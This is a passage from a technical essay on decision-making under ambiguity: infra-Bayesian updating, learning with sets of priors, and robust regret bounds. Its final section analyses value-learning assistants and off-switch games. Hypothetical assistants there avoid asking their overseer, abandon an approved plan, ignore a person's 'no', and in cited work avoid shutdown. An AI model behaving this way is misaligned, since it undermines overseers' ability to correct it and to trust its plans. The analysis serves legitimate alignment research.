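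A small change to the example makes the agent's choice harder to accept. Suppose that in REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" after the coin lands heads pays 0.1 instead of 0. Once the coin has landed heads, the worst case is 0.1 for saying "heads" and still 0 for saying "tails". The infra-Bayesian agent says "tails" anyway, and one may ask why its earlier point of view should take priority over its present one.

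Kosoy replies that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent to derive today's beliefs from yesterday's. Her update describes what the earlier agent would want its successor to do if it could enforce its wishes. Researchers also judge a learning algorithm by guarantees that hold from the start, so they have a reason to want it to stay consistent with its starting point. She accepts that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning. Her reply is a good argument for designing an agent to use the rule, but it does not show that an agent that prefers to say "heads" after seeing heads has made a mistake.

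### The urn and the matching coins

In the urn example, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. For an act that pays b on black and r on red, with g on yellow, the value in advance is

$$h(f_E g)=\tfrac13 b+\tfrac23 g+\min_{\alpha}\ \alpha\,(r-g).$$

If yellow would have paid 0, the worst case is always α = 1/4. The formula then gives

$$h(f\mid E,0)=\frac{\tfrac13 b+\tfrac14 r}{\tfrac7{12}}=\tfrac47\,b+\tfrac37\,r.$$

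If yellow would have paid 1, the worst case is always α = 5/12, because red cannot pay more than 1. Then

$$h(f\mid E,1)=\frac{\big(\tfrac13 b+\tfrac5{12}r+\tfrac14\big)-\tfrac14}{1-\tfrac14}=\tfrac49\,b+\tfrac59\,r.$$

In the first version the agent gives black a weight of 4/7 and bets on black. In the second it gives red a weight of 5/9, the same as its Dempster-Shafer posterior, and bets on red. It keeps both of Ellsberg's choices. It also turns down Hanany and Klibanoff's hedge in both versions, since both weights are greater than 19/36.

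In each version the agent behaves like an expected-utility agent with a single distribution, although it has seen only one ball. When yellow pays 0, it acts as though the urn held 30 red balls, the composition that made the observation least likely. When yellow pays 1, it acts as though the urn held 50 red balls, the composition that made the observation most likely. The weights therefore keep the agent's choices in line with its plan, but they are poor estimates of the urn's contents.

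In the matching example, the agent plans to bet on heads after either signal instead of taking a sure 0.4. After a match, the prior with bias θ has a stored value of (1 − θ)/2, the probability that the coins would have differed and X would have landed heads. Before renormalising, the two options are worth

$$\text{bet}:\ \min_\theta\Big[\tfrac\theta2+\tfrac{1-\theta}2\Big]=0.5,\qquad \text{sure } 0.4:\ \min_\theta\Big[0.2+\tfrac{1-\theta}2\Big]=0.25.$$

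The agent keeps its bet. A mismatch gives the same values, with θ and 1 − θ exchanged. The signal can't make the agent abandon its plan, so the agent has no incentive to avoid seeing it.

After renormalising, the bet is worth 0.9 and the sure payment 0.4. Under full Bayesian updating, the bet would have been worth 0.1. If unexpectedly offered a sure 0.85 after a match, the infra-Bayesian agent would refuse it, because accepting would lower its original guarantee from 0.5 to 0.475. The guarantee falls because, if Y nearly always lands heads, the bet on X is most likely to win after a match.

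The agent's choice after a match also depends on what it planned to do after a mismatch. If it assumed that it would have taken the 0.4 after a mismatch, its stored value after a match would be 0.2 for every θ. The bet would then be worth 0.25 and the sure payment 0.4, so it would take the payment. Taking the payment after both signals is therefore as stable under the update as betting after both, even though it guarantees only 0.4. The rule prevents the agent from abandoning a good plan but does not help it find one, so an agent that improves its plan one branch at a time can get stuck with the worse plan.

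### Priors over hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent is not pessimistic about everything. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages over hypotheses in the ordinary way. If hypothesis i has probability ζᵢ and worst-case expectation hᵢ, the agent values an act at Σζᵢhᵢ(f). There is a counterpart of Bayes' theorem for updating this mixture:

$$h(f\mid E,g)=\frac{\sum_i \zeta_i\,P_i\,h_i(f\mid E,g)}{\sum_i \zeta_i\,P_i},\qquad P_i=h_i(1_E g)-h_i(0_E g).$$

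The agent updates each hypothesis separately, then multiplies its probability by Pᵢ, which plays the role of a likelihood. If every hypothesis contains only one distribution, Pᵢ is the probability of E and the theorem reduces to the usual Bayes' theorem.

With larger sets, the off-event payoff can affect which hypothesis gains probability. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the ambiguous urn and 1/2 to an urn with exactly 40 balls of each colour. The likelihood of "not yellow" is 2/3 for the known urn. For the ambiguous urn, it is 7/12 if yellow would have paid 0 and 3/4 if yellow would have paid 1. Observing "not yellow" therefore lowers the probability of the ambiguous urn to 7/15 in the first case and raises it to 9/17 in the second.

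Kosoy uses these mixtures to answer the objection that worst-case reasoning is absurd because, in the worst case, the agent might die in the next few seconds whatever it does. Suppose the agent gives 5 percent probability to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, including a meteor strike that makes all its actions worthless. This hypothesis adds 0 to the value of every policy, so it doesn't change which policy the agent chooses. After an observation, any hypothesis under which the agent's choices no longer affect the value it is guaranteed has Pᵢ = 0 and drops out of the mixture.

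The reply works if some of the agent's hypotheses are narrow enough to be useful, but it doesn't help within a hypothesis. An agent that assigned probability 1 to the set of priors in the matching example would still judge every plan by its worst θ.

### Costs and criticism

Infra-Bayesian updating, like every rule that depends on the earlier plan, requires a policy for branches that did not occur. The numbers it stores only reduce what the agent has to remember after the update.

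An infra-Bayesian agent also needs a utility function to update its beliefs, because the stored numbers are amounts of utility. If its goals change, it can't simply apply the new goals to its old updated beliefs, as a Bayesian could.

A third cost is that an updated set is generally no longer a set of probability distributions. The urn hides this when yellow pays 0 or 1, because a single distribution then supplies every worst case. If yellow would have paid 1/2, the agent needs two a-measures after "not yellow":

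| Urn | Weight on black | Weight on red | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red balls | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 50 red balls | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0 |

The weights add up to 7/8 in the first row and 9/8 in the second, and the agent can't rescale either row to 1 without changing its choices. Leaving the weights unscaled is also why the rule needs only the chosen plan, while Hanany and Klibanoff's maxmin rules also need the menu of available plans. The rule preserves the agent's ranking of all acts that agree outside E, but the updated agent no longer ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

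Critics have asked what a set of a-measures could represent. A set of priors amounts to a claim that the true distribution is one of its members, whereas a set of a-measures looks more like a summary of how the agent wants to behave. Kosoy answers that both can be read as guarantees. With a plain set of priors, the agent is guaranteed a certain expected utility if the true distribution is in the set, and nothing otherwise. With a-measures, the guaranteed amount varies with the true distribution, so one can think of the set as having fuzzy edges. This reading gives the set a meaning, but the guarantee still includes value from branches that did not occur.

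Another criticism is that perfect dynamic consistency may not be worth the computation it requires when an agent has limited computing power, especially if nobody can exploit the agent's lapses. Kosoy sees no reason to weaken the requirement in a theory that already meets it, but expects practical algorithms to use simpler updates. She has also said that good learning algorithms probably matter more in practice than a good update rule. Gelb's newer introduction to the theory, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, fits this view. It uses plain sets of priors for hypotheses, policies and learning, and introduces more general objects only in its last part. Kosoy and Appel now recommend it in place of their own introduction, whose notation they call obsolete.

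The most practical complaint is that the theory has many definitions and few results about how well its agents perform. For several years it also had no working agent to test.

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent in 2026. It stores only the corner points of its set of a-measures, since the worst case always occurs at one of them. The first step of the update is linear, so it creates no new corner points and the agent only has to update the ones it has stored. They ran four kinds of test on the agent.

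The first test checked the program against ordinary Bayesian learning. The agent chose repeatedly between two levers with fixed but unknown chances of giving a reward of 1. With a single a-measure, it made the same choices as a Bayesian agent with the same prior in all four versions of the problem, as the theory requires.

In the second test, the chances could change before every pull. The agent knew only that the first lever paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always pulled the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per pull than the better lever would, whereas always pulling the first could earn 0.5 less. However, the Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform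 prior would also have chosen the second lever, so the test shows the danger of a badly chosen prior more than any advantage over Bayesian agents in general.

In the predictor test, the rewards depended on a forecast of the agent's policy. The agent chose the best policy at every level of forecasting accuracy, but it already knew the accuracy and all the rewards, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test involved a trap. One lever paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying lever also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever paid more, but none to whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that gave a risky world a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Some of these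 were greedy, always choosing the lever with the higher expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as though it were true.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
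| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as the greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than the Bayesians with the wrong one. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The better lever pays 0.4 more per pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse lever 99 times. It learned which lever paid more but avoided that lever because it might be trapped.

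The experiment did not include a Bayesian with a more moderate prior. The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped lever adds 9.6 to expected regret. An agent that knew which lever gave more reward would avoid the trapped lever whenever it assigned a risky world a probability above 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4 percent. A greedy Bayesian that started at 10 percent or 50 percent would probably have been cautious too.

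The tests show that an agent can carry out the infra-Bayesian update and that worst-case choice can protect the agent from a confident mistake. None of them compared the update with full Bayesian updating of the same set of priors, or gave the agent a plan that full Bayesian updating would have made it abandon. Implementing the dynamic urn or the matching example with both updating rules would test whether storing off-event value improves the agent's choices.

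## Learning over many observations

The reversals described so far followed only one or two observations. They might stop if the agent keeps observing. If its set of priors shrinks to a single distribution, maxmin becomes ordinary expected utility, which meets both demands on sequential choice. Whether the set shrinks depends on how wide it was at the start and how the agent updates it.

### A coin of unknown bias

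Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent's priors put the probability that it favours heads anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Full Bayesian updating applies Bayes' rule to every prior. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't) by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After eight heads and two tails, the agent's probabilities that the coin favours heads range only from 0.9994 to 0.9999, so almost no ambiguity remains.

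Now suppose the initial range is 0 to 1. The set then includes a prior that gives probability 1 to the coin favouring tails, and no number of heads can change that. The range stays at 0 to 1, and the probability of heads on the next toss stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The range still doesn't narrow if the two priors at 0 and 1 are left out. Each remaining prior would eventually converge to the truth, but some give the truth so little initial probability that any given number of tosses barely moves them. The whole set converges only if every prior gives the truth at least some fixed positive probability.

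The same is true if the bias can be anything from 0 to 1. If each prior carries as much weight as two earlier tosses with unknown results, then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 0.58 to 0.75 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and 0.69 to 0.71 after 70 in 100. If the priors can carry any weight, the range never narrows.

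### Discarding hypotheses that fit badly

An agent whose set of priors is too wide can still learn if it drops those that predicted badly. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) proposes a likelihood test for doing so. The agent keeps a theory only if the probability it assigned to the data is at least α times the probability assigned by the best theory, where α is between 0 and 1. This resembles Kovach's threshold, but the agent applies the test to the entire history each time, so a discarded theory can return if later data support it.

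If the probability that the coin favours heads initially ranges from 0 to 1 and α = 0.01, the range does not change until heads outnumber tails by four. It then narrows to 0.61 to 1. When heads outnumber tails by ten, the probability is above 0.9999 under every remaining prior.

Epstein and Schneider also allow for ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. They describe three urns, each containing five balls that are black or white. In each urn, a fair coin toss decides the colour of one ball, the "coin ball". In the simplest urn, two of the other four balls are black and two are white. In the second, the agent knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour. In the third, the coin ball keeps its colour, but before every draw a new administrator replaces the other four balls, again with at least one of each colour.

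Suppose the agent considers every permitted mixture, and 60 percent of a very large number of draws are black. The agent's probability that the next ball is black changes as follows.

| Other four balls | Before any draws | After many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Two black, two white | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Unknown but fixed | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Unknown and replaced before each draw | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

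In the last case, the agent becomes sure that the coin ball is black. If 60 of 100 draws are black, the data are about 315 times as probable under the best explanation with a black coin ball as under the best one with a white coin ball. But the agent learns nothing about the four balls the next administrator will choose, so the range is as wide as it was at the start.

The agent can also become less certain as it learns. Its probability that the coin ball is black starts at exactly 1/2. If α is 0.1, this probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 after five draws, three of them black. A run of black balls then narrows the range, and an unexpected white one widens it again.

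Epstein and Schneider prove that, when the number of hypotheses is finite, the agent's beliefs about the fixed features converge to a single hypothesis under four conditions. The observed frequencies must approach stable values, one hypothesis must fit them better than any other, at least one prior must give that hypothesis a positive probability, and the positive probabilities that priors give it must not be arbitrarily small. As long as α is above 0, its value affects only how fast the beliefs converge. Massimo Marinacci had shown in 2002 that ambiguity disappears in the long run for repeated draws from a fixed urn.

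They apply the model to an investor who is learning the average monthly return on stocks. After t months with an average return of r̄ₜ, the investor's range for the expected return is

$$\bar r_t\ \pm\ \Big(\bar\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}}{\sqrt t}\Big),$$

where σ is the monthly volatility and λ̄ limits the influences the investor does not hope to understand. The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but the first does not. As the range narrows, the investor gradually puts more money into stocks. A Bayesian investor with logarithmic utility would invest the same share whether the same average came from ten months of data or a thousand.

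This agent discards theories but does not reverse its plans, because Epstein and Schneider specify in advance which probabilities for the next observation it will consider after each possible history. Its set of priors over whole sequences of observations is therefore rectangular and, as with other rectangular sets, can make known odds ambiguous.

### When repeated updates settle down

Some learning algorithms repeatedly apply an update to a set of distributions. In *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) study when such an update has a fixed point, a set that it leaves unchanged. They prove that at least one exists if the space of outcomes is compact (any finite space is) and the update is continuous, meaning that a small change in the set produces only a small change in the result.

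An update that isn't continuous may never settle. In a version of Caprio and colleagues' counterexample, the update raises both ends of a range of probabilities by 0.1 if the upper end is below 0.9, and otherwise lowers them by 0.1. Starting from 0.3 to 0.7, the range moves to 0.4 to 0.8, then to 0.5 to 0.9, and then alternates between these two ranges forever. Caprio and colleagues warn that hard thresholds and rules that select a single best model can break continuity. Epstein and Schneider's likelihood test has a threshold of this kind.

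A fixed point may also be unrelated to the truth. If the coin landed heads every time, full Bayesian updating would have three fixed points: certainty that the coin favours heads, certainty that it favours tails, and the full range from 0 to 1. Caprio and colleagues show that every starting set converges to the same fixed point if the update always brings any two different sets closer together. Full Bayesian updating cannot meet this condition because it leaves more than one set unchanged.

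Real data also change from one step to the next, so the agent doesn't apply the same update each time. For updates that keep a smaller set inside a larger one, Caprio and colleagues construct two sequences of sets that bound every possible path from below and above, even if the path never converges.

### Sets rebuilt from fresh data

A robust planner that builds a new set around each new estimate, instead of updating the old set, can reverse its plan. Yanç gives an example that works with the coin above. The agent's best estimate of the probability that the coin favours heads is 1/2, with a range of 0.3 to 0.7. It will see one toss, then choose between a sure 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 if the coin favours heads and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the toss lands heads. The best estimate becomes 0.8, and Bayes' rule turns the ends of the range into

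$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.632,\qquad \frac{0.8\times0.7}{0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3}\approx0.903.$$

With this range, the risky option is worth 2 × 0.632 − 1 ≈ 0.263, so the agent takes the sure 0.3. If it instead builds a new range of 0.7 to 0.9 around the estimate of 0.8, the risky option is worth 0.4, so the agent takes it.

Full Bayesian updating would not have reversed this plan. Evaluated in advance, taking the sure payment after either result guarantees 0.3, while taking the risky option after heads and the sure payment after tails guarantees only 0.286. Yanç calls this kind of loss, measured by the earlier set, the price of relearning.

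Making each set rectangular does not solve the problem, because the agent replaces the set instead of updating it. A sophisticated agent can plan around the replacement, but to measure the resulting loss, it must also evaluate its future choices under each of its earlier sets. Replacing the set can also affect the data. In Yanç's pricing model, a seller that replaces its set may lower its price, which makes its sales data less informative and preserves the uncertainty that leads it to replace the set again.

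An agent can avoid the reversal by making each new set the full Bayesian update of the old one. Yanç proves that, under certain assumptions, such a rule can't also shrink the set to the truth unless the set contained only one distribution to begin with, in which case there was no ambiguity.

In the coin example, each toss changes the odds by the same factor under every prior, so the highest odds in the set are always 49/9, or about 5.4, times the lowest. After 50 heads and 50 tails, full Bayesian updating returns the agent to its original range of 0.3 to 0.7. A rule that narrows the range around 1/2 as the sample grows therefore cannot match full Bayesian updating.

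The theorem assumes finitely many hypotheses and that every distribution in the set gives each of them a positive probability. The set must be compact and change continuously with the best estimate. The possible observations must include arbitrarily weak evidence, which barely changes the estimate, and combinations of observations must be able to bring the estimate arbitrarily close to any other. "Convergence" here means that the whole set shrinks to a single distribution that still gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

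Because of that last assumption, the theorem applies only to systems whose sets of probabilities converge to an estimate that remains uncertain. If the coin does favour heads, full Bayesian updating starts with ambiguity, stays consistent with earlier sets and converges to the truth. The theorem does not exclude this, because the limit gives the other hypothesis a probability of 0. The range narrows only because all its probabilities approach 1, while the ratio between the highest and lowest odds never changes.

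### Guarantees on total reward

One can also measure how much reward a learning agent loses relative to a benchmark. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider an agent that picks an action a in each of T rounds, sees an outcome o and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M maps each action a to a set M(a) of outcome distributions. In each round, nature may choose any distribution in M(a) for the agent's action a, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

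The benchmark is the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew M, and regret is the shortfall from that benchmark:

$$V_M=\max_a\ \min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r(a,o)],\qquad \text{regret}=T\,V_M-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big].$$

The regret of a learning algorithm is its largest shortfall over all the ways nature can behave consistently with M.

For example, suppose one lever pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The benchmark is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the second lever has no positive regret, even if the first pays with probability 0.7 throughout and the second with only 0.4. A stricter benchmark would be the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject it because, for some robust Markov decision processes, regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

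Their algorithm has to estimate how nature behaves and choose actions that either earn a good reward or help it distinguish between hypotheses. It estimates nature's behavior with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor against the market's forecasts, and the algorithm sets those forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying outside the set of a true hypothesis, that bettor would eventually own more than the total wealth, which is impossible.

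Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. If a true hypothesis implies only that an action's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual average is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is still consistent with the hypothesis. The market therefore includes another bettor, which profits when forecasts overestimate the reward.

The difficulty of choosing actions depends on a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε). Roughly, it measures how much reward the agent may have to give up because of hypotheses that it can't distinguish from its forecasts at a precision of ε. The main bound is

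$$\text{regret}\ \le\ 2T\,\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)+A+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{B/T},$$

where B limits the total error of the forecasts, A limits their total optimism, and δ is the chance that these limits fail. With finitely many hypotheses, B grows only with the logarithm of their number and A grows like √T.

Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than a power of T below 1, so that regret per round tends to zero. A problem is learnable if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the errors A and B grow more slowly than T. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the problem is not learnable in this sense.

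For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, there is an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new bound requires a limit on expected total reward, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

### What an efficient algorithm can learn

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) aim for an algorithm that also runs in polynomial time. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks an option, called an arm, and sees only that arm's outcome. In their robust version, arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that restrict the average outcome of each arm, and nature may choose any outcome distribution whose average satisfies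 them. The solution set must also cut through the ball of outcomes at a clear angle rather than nearly graze its surface.

For this class, Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee slower growth, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T was already a known lower bound.

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes that it has learned nature can produce. It picks the arm with the best worst-case score, where outcomes outside the ellipsoid count but carry a penalty. It plays that arm until the average outcome gives enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T. The agent may never learn the true equations, but it doesn't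 need to learn about outcomes that nature never produces.

Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the arms form a general polytope, or the equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters. The first change is particularly important because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In all three cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

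### What low regret implies about reversals

Regret adds up lost reward over all the rounds, so a bound on regret limits the total loss from an agent's mistakes without ruling out any particular mistake. If regret over T rounds is at most √T, an agent that plays a million rounds loses at most 0.001 per round on average, but it could still lose the entire guaranteed reward in 1,000 of those rounds.

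However, a low-regret agent can't keep making the same reversal that lowers its payoff if regret is measured against complete plans. Suppose it faces the matching example in every round, with a sure 0.4 as the alternative to betting on heads. If its action for the round is a complete plan, the benchmark is 0.5 per round, the value of betting after either signal. An agent that plans to bet but always takes the 0.4 has a regret of 0.1T after T rounds, which exceeds any sublinear bound when T is large enough.

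Modelling the same rounds as a robust Markov decision process removes this protection. "Match" and "no match" are then separate states, so the bet guarantees only 0.1, as it does over the rectangular hull. The benchmark falls to 0.4, so an agent that always takes the sure payment has no regret. Appel and Kosoy's bound for these processes therefore does not rule out a reversal in every round.

All these guarantees also assume that the same actions and the same guaranteed reward are available in every round, whatever the agent did before. They do not cover a reversal in a decision that the agent faces only once, or one that permanently worsens its later options.

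## Agents that learn human values from feedback

An AI assistant that is unsure what a person wants faces many one-time decisions, such as whether to delete a folder, though it can often ask first. Researchers have studied parts of this problem, but the value-learning versions of the matching and urn examples below are deductions from decision theory and do not describe any existing system.

### Values as the unknown state

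Suppose the assistant has a list of candidate reward functions u₁, …, uₙ, one of which describes what the person values. It holds a set of priors C over the candidates and picks the action a with the highest value of

$$V(a)=\min_{p\in C}\ \sum_i p(i)\,u_i(a).$$

This is maxmin expected utility, where a state specifies which values are right. A state can also include how the person would answer a question. The earlier results then apply, because their proofs don't depend on what the states describe.

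The translation requires the candidates to share a utility scale. Multiplying a reward function by 10 doesn't change which choices are best under it, so a designer cannot infer the right scale from a person's choices. But the scale can change what an agent does when it is unsure which candidate is right. Suppose an action is worth 1 under one candidate and 0 under another, the two are equally likely, and a default is worth 0.4 under both. The agent takes the action, which is worth 0.5 on average. If a designer multiplies the second candidate by 10, the default is worth 2.2 on average and the agent takes it instead. Agents with a single prior have the same problem.

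In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) set the scale by giving every candidate the same mean and variance under a reference policy. As they point out, which mean and variance they choose doesn't affect which policy is best, but requiring all candidates to share them is still a judgement about how to compare one possible set of values with another.

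### An answer that may mean the reverse

In the feedback version of the matching example, an assistant can delete a folder or archive it. The person wants it deleted with a known probability of 1/2. Deleting is worth 1 if the person wants it and 0 otherwise, and archiving is worth 0.4 either way. The assistant can ask, but with some probability r between 0.1 and 0.9, "yes" means no and "no" means yes. This could happen if the person replies by ticking a box and the assistant doesn't know whether a tick means "delete" or "keep".

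The assistant hears "yes" with probability 1/2 whatever r is, and

$$P(\text{wanted}\mid\text{yes})=1-r,\qquad P(\text{wanted}\mid\text{no})=r.$$

The fair coin X corresponds to what the person wants, and coin Y to whether their answer is straightforward. If the assistant doesn't ask, it deletes the folder, which is worth 0.5. After either answer, the worst-case value of deleting is 0.1, so the assistant archives the folder instead, which is worth 0.4. If it foresees this, it will accept a loss of up to 0.1 to avoid asking.

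Few assistants would be this unsure what "yes" means, but a much narrower range can have the same effect. Suppose r is at least 0.1 and at most R.

| Highest possible r | After "yes" | After "no" | Worst-case value of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R below 0.4 | delete | archive | 0.7 − R/2, more than 0.5 | ask |
| R between 0.4 and 0.6 | delete | archive | 0.7 − R/2, less than 0.5 | avoid asking |
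| R above 0.6 | archive | archive | 0.4 | avoid asking |

If R is 0.5, the assistant is sure that the answer is at worst noise, but it would still give up as much as 0.05 to avoid hearing it. After a "no" it would archive the folder, and if the answer was noise, it would have taken 0.4 instead of a bet worth 0.5.

Asking again increases the assistant's uncertainty. With the original range for r, if each answer has the same independent chance of being reversed, two answers of "yes" put the probability that the person wants the deletion anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.99. More answers can't settle what "yes" means, because someone who wants the deletion and reverses 10 percent of their answers produces the same pattern as someone who doesn't want it and reverses 90 percent. The assistant needs evidence whose meaning it already knows, such as seeing the person restore a folder it deleted.

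### Asking with a single prior

Much of the interest in agents that are unsure of human values comes from the hope that they will have an incentive to consult people. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a utility function that only the person knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a simple case in which a robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person approve it or switch the robot off. If the robot maximises expected utility and the person approves exactly the actions that benefit them, proposing is never worse than acting or doing nothing.

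*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of a robot that may book an expensive hotel for a person called Alice. If the robot thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10. Proposing it to her first has an expected value of 18, because she will approve with probability 0.6 and will then gain 30 on average.

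Neth argues that this guarantee depends on strong assumptions. One is that the robot values learning, which may be false if it has a set of priors. Another is that Alice's answer reveals what she wants. Suppose the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, and Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The expected value is 40 if the robot books at once and 40.5 − 41ε if it lets her decide, so it stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. It would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself, but it might ignore her.

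Using a set of priors does not by itself stop a robot from deferring to a human. In the original game, proposing an action yields the higher of its value and 0 under every candidate reward function, so a robot that maximizes worst-case value has no reason to avoid proposing. In the folder example, the robot avoids asking because it is also unsure how the human's answers relate to the human's values.

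Ambiguity about values can make a robot more willing to defer. Suppose Alice gains 45 from the hotel if she likes it and loses 5 if she doesn't, and when asked, she gives the wrong answer 2 percent of the time. A robot that is 90 percent sure she will like it books without asking, because booking has an expected value of 40 and deferring to her has one of 39.7. Another robot puts the probability anywhere between 50 and 90 percent and judges each option by its lowest expected value. It defers, because that value is 20 for booking and 22 for deferring.

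Later versions of the game relax other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for arbitrary human irrationality, but its robot still has a single distribution. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the person have different information. As a result, the robot sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even when the person is perfectly rational, and limited communication between them can make the robot defer less. Both results hold without ambiguity aversion, so a robot can avoid oversight without having a set of priors.

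### Dropping an announced plan

The urn example shows how an assistant can ask for feedback and still be unreliable. Suppose an assistant is booking a train for someone who cares most about either price, comfort or speed. The probability that price matters most is exactly 1/3. The remaining 2/3 is split between comfort and speed in an unknown way, but each has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. A booking is worth 1 if it suits what the person cares about most and 0 otherwise.

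The assistant will first ask whether speed matters most, and the person will answer truthfully. If the answer is yes, the assistant will book the fastest train. If the answer is no, it must choose between the cheapest and the most comfortable. These correspond to bets on black and red when yellow pays 1, so the best plan in advance is to book the comfortable train after a "no", with a value of 2/3 for the whole plan. The assistant tells its overseer that it will follow this plan.

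The person then says that speed doesn't matter most, and a full Bayesian assistant books the cheap train, just as it switches from red to black with the urn. The assistant was honest when it announced its plan, and the plan covered this answer. But it followed a different plan from the one the overseer approved, and the plan it followed had a worst-case value of 7/12 before the answer.

Unlike the assistant with the folder, this assistant wants to ask, because its best booking without an answer is worth only 1/3. It would also accept a loss of up to 1/12 to have the overseer hold it to its plan.

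### What the repairs do to feedback

Each repair removes the incentive to avoid the question about the folder, but none of them makes the assistant follow the answer.

| Assistant | Attitude to asking | After either answer | Worst-case value if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian, sophisticated | pays up to 0.1 to avoid it | archives | 0.4 |
| Rectangular | indifferent | archives | 0.4 |
| Plan-keeping or infra-Bayesian | indifferent | deletes | 0.5 |

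The rectangular assistant's probability that the person wants the deletion ranges between 0.1 and 0.9 from the start, so it always archives the folder. It also announces that it will book the cheap train and does so, which makes it predictable but leaves the value at 7/12.

An assistant that uses Hanany and Klibanoff's rules or infra-Bayesian updating keeps to its best plan, which is to delete the folder even if the person says "no". This makes sense if "no" may well mean yes, but an overseer would probably find it more alarming than not being asked. If r could be at most 0.3, the best plan would be to delete only after "yes", and the assistant would follow the answer. Whether it follows the answer therefore depends on its set of priors, since the updating rule only ensures that it carries out its plan.

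Keeping to the plan can give worse results if the set was wrong. Suppose the designers specified that half of all people want the deletion, but only a fifth do. The plan-keeping assistant deletes the folder every time and gets 0.2 on average. A full Bayesian assistant that has to ask will archive the folder after either answer and get 0.4. Archiving, the default, looked like a mistake from the original point of view, but here it protects the person from the designers' error.

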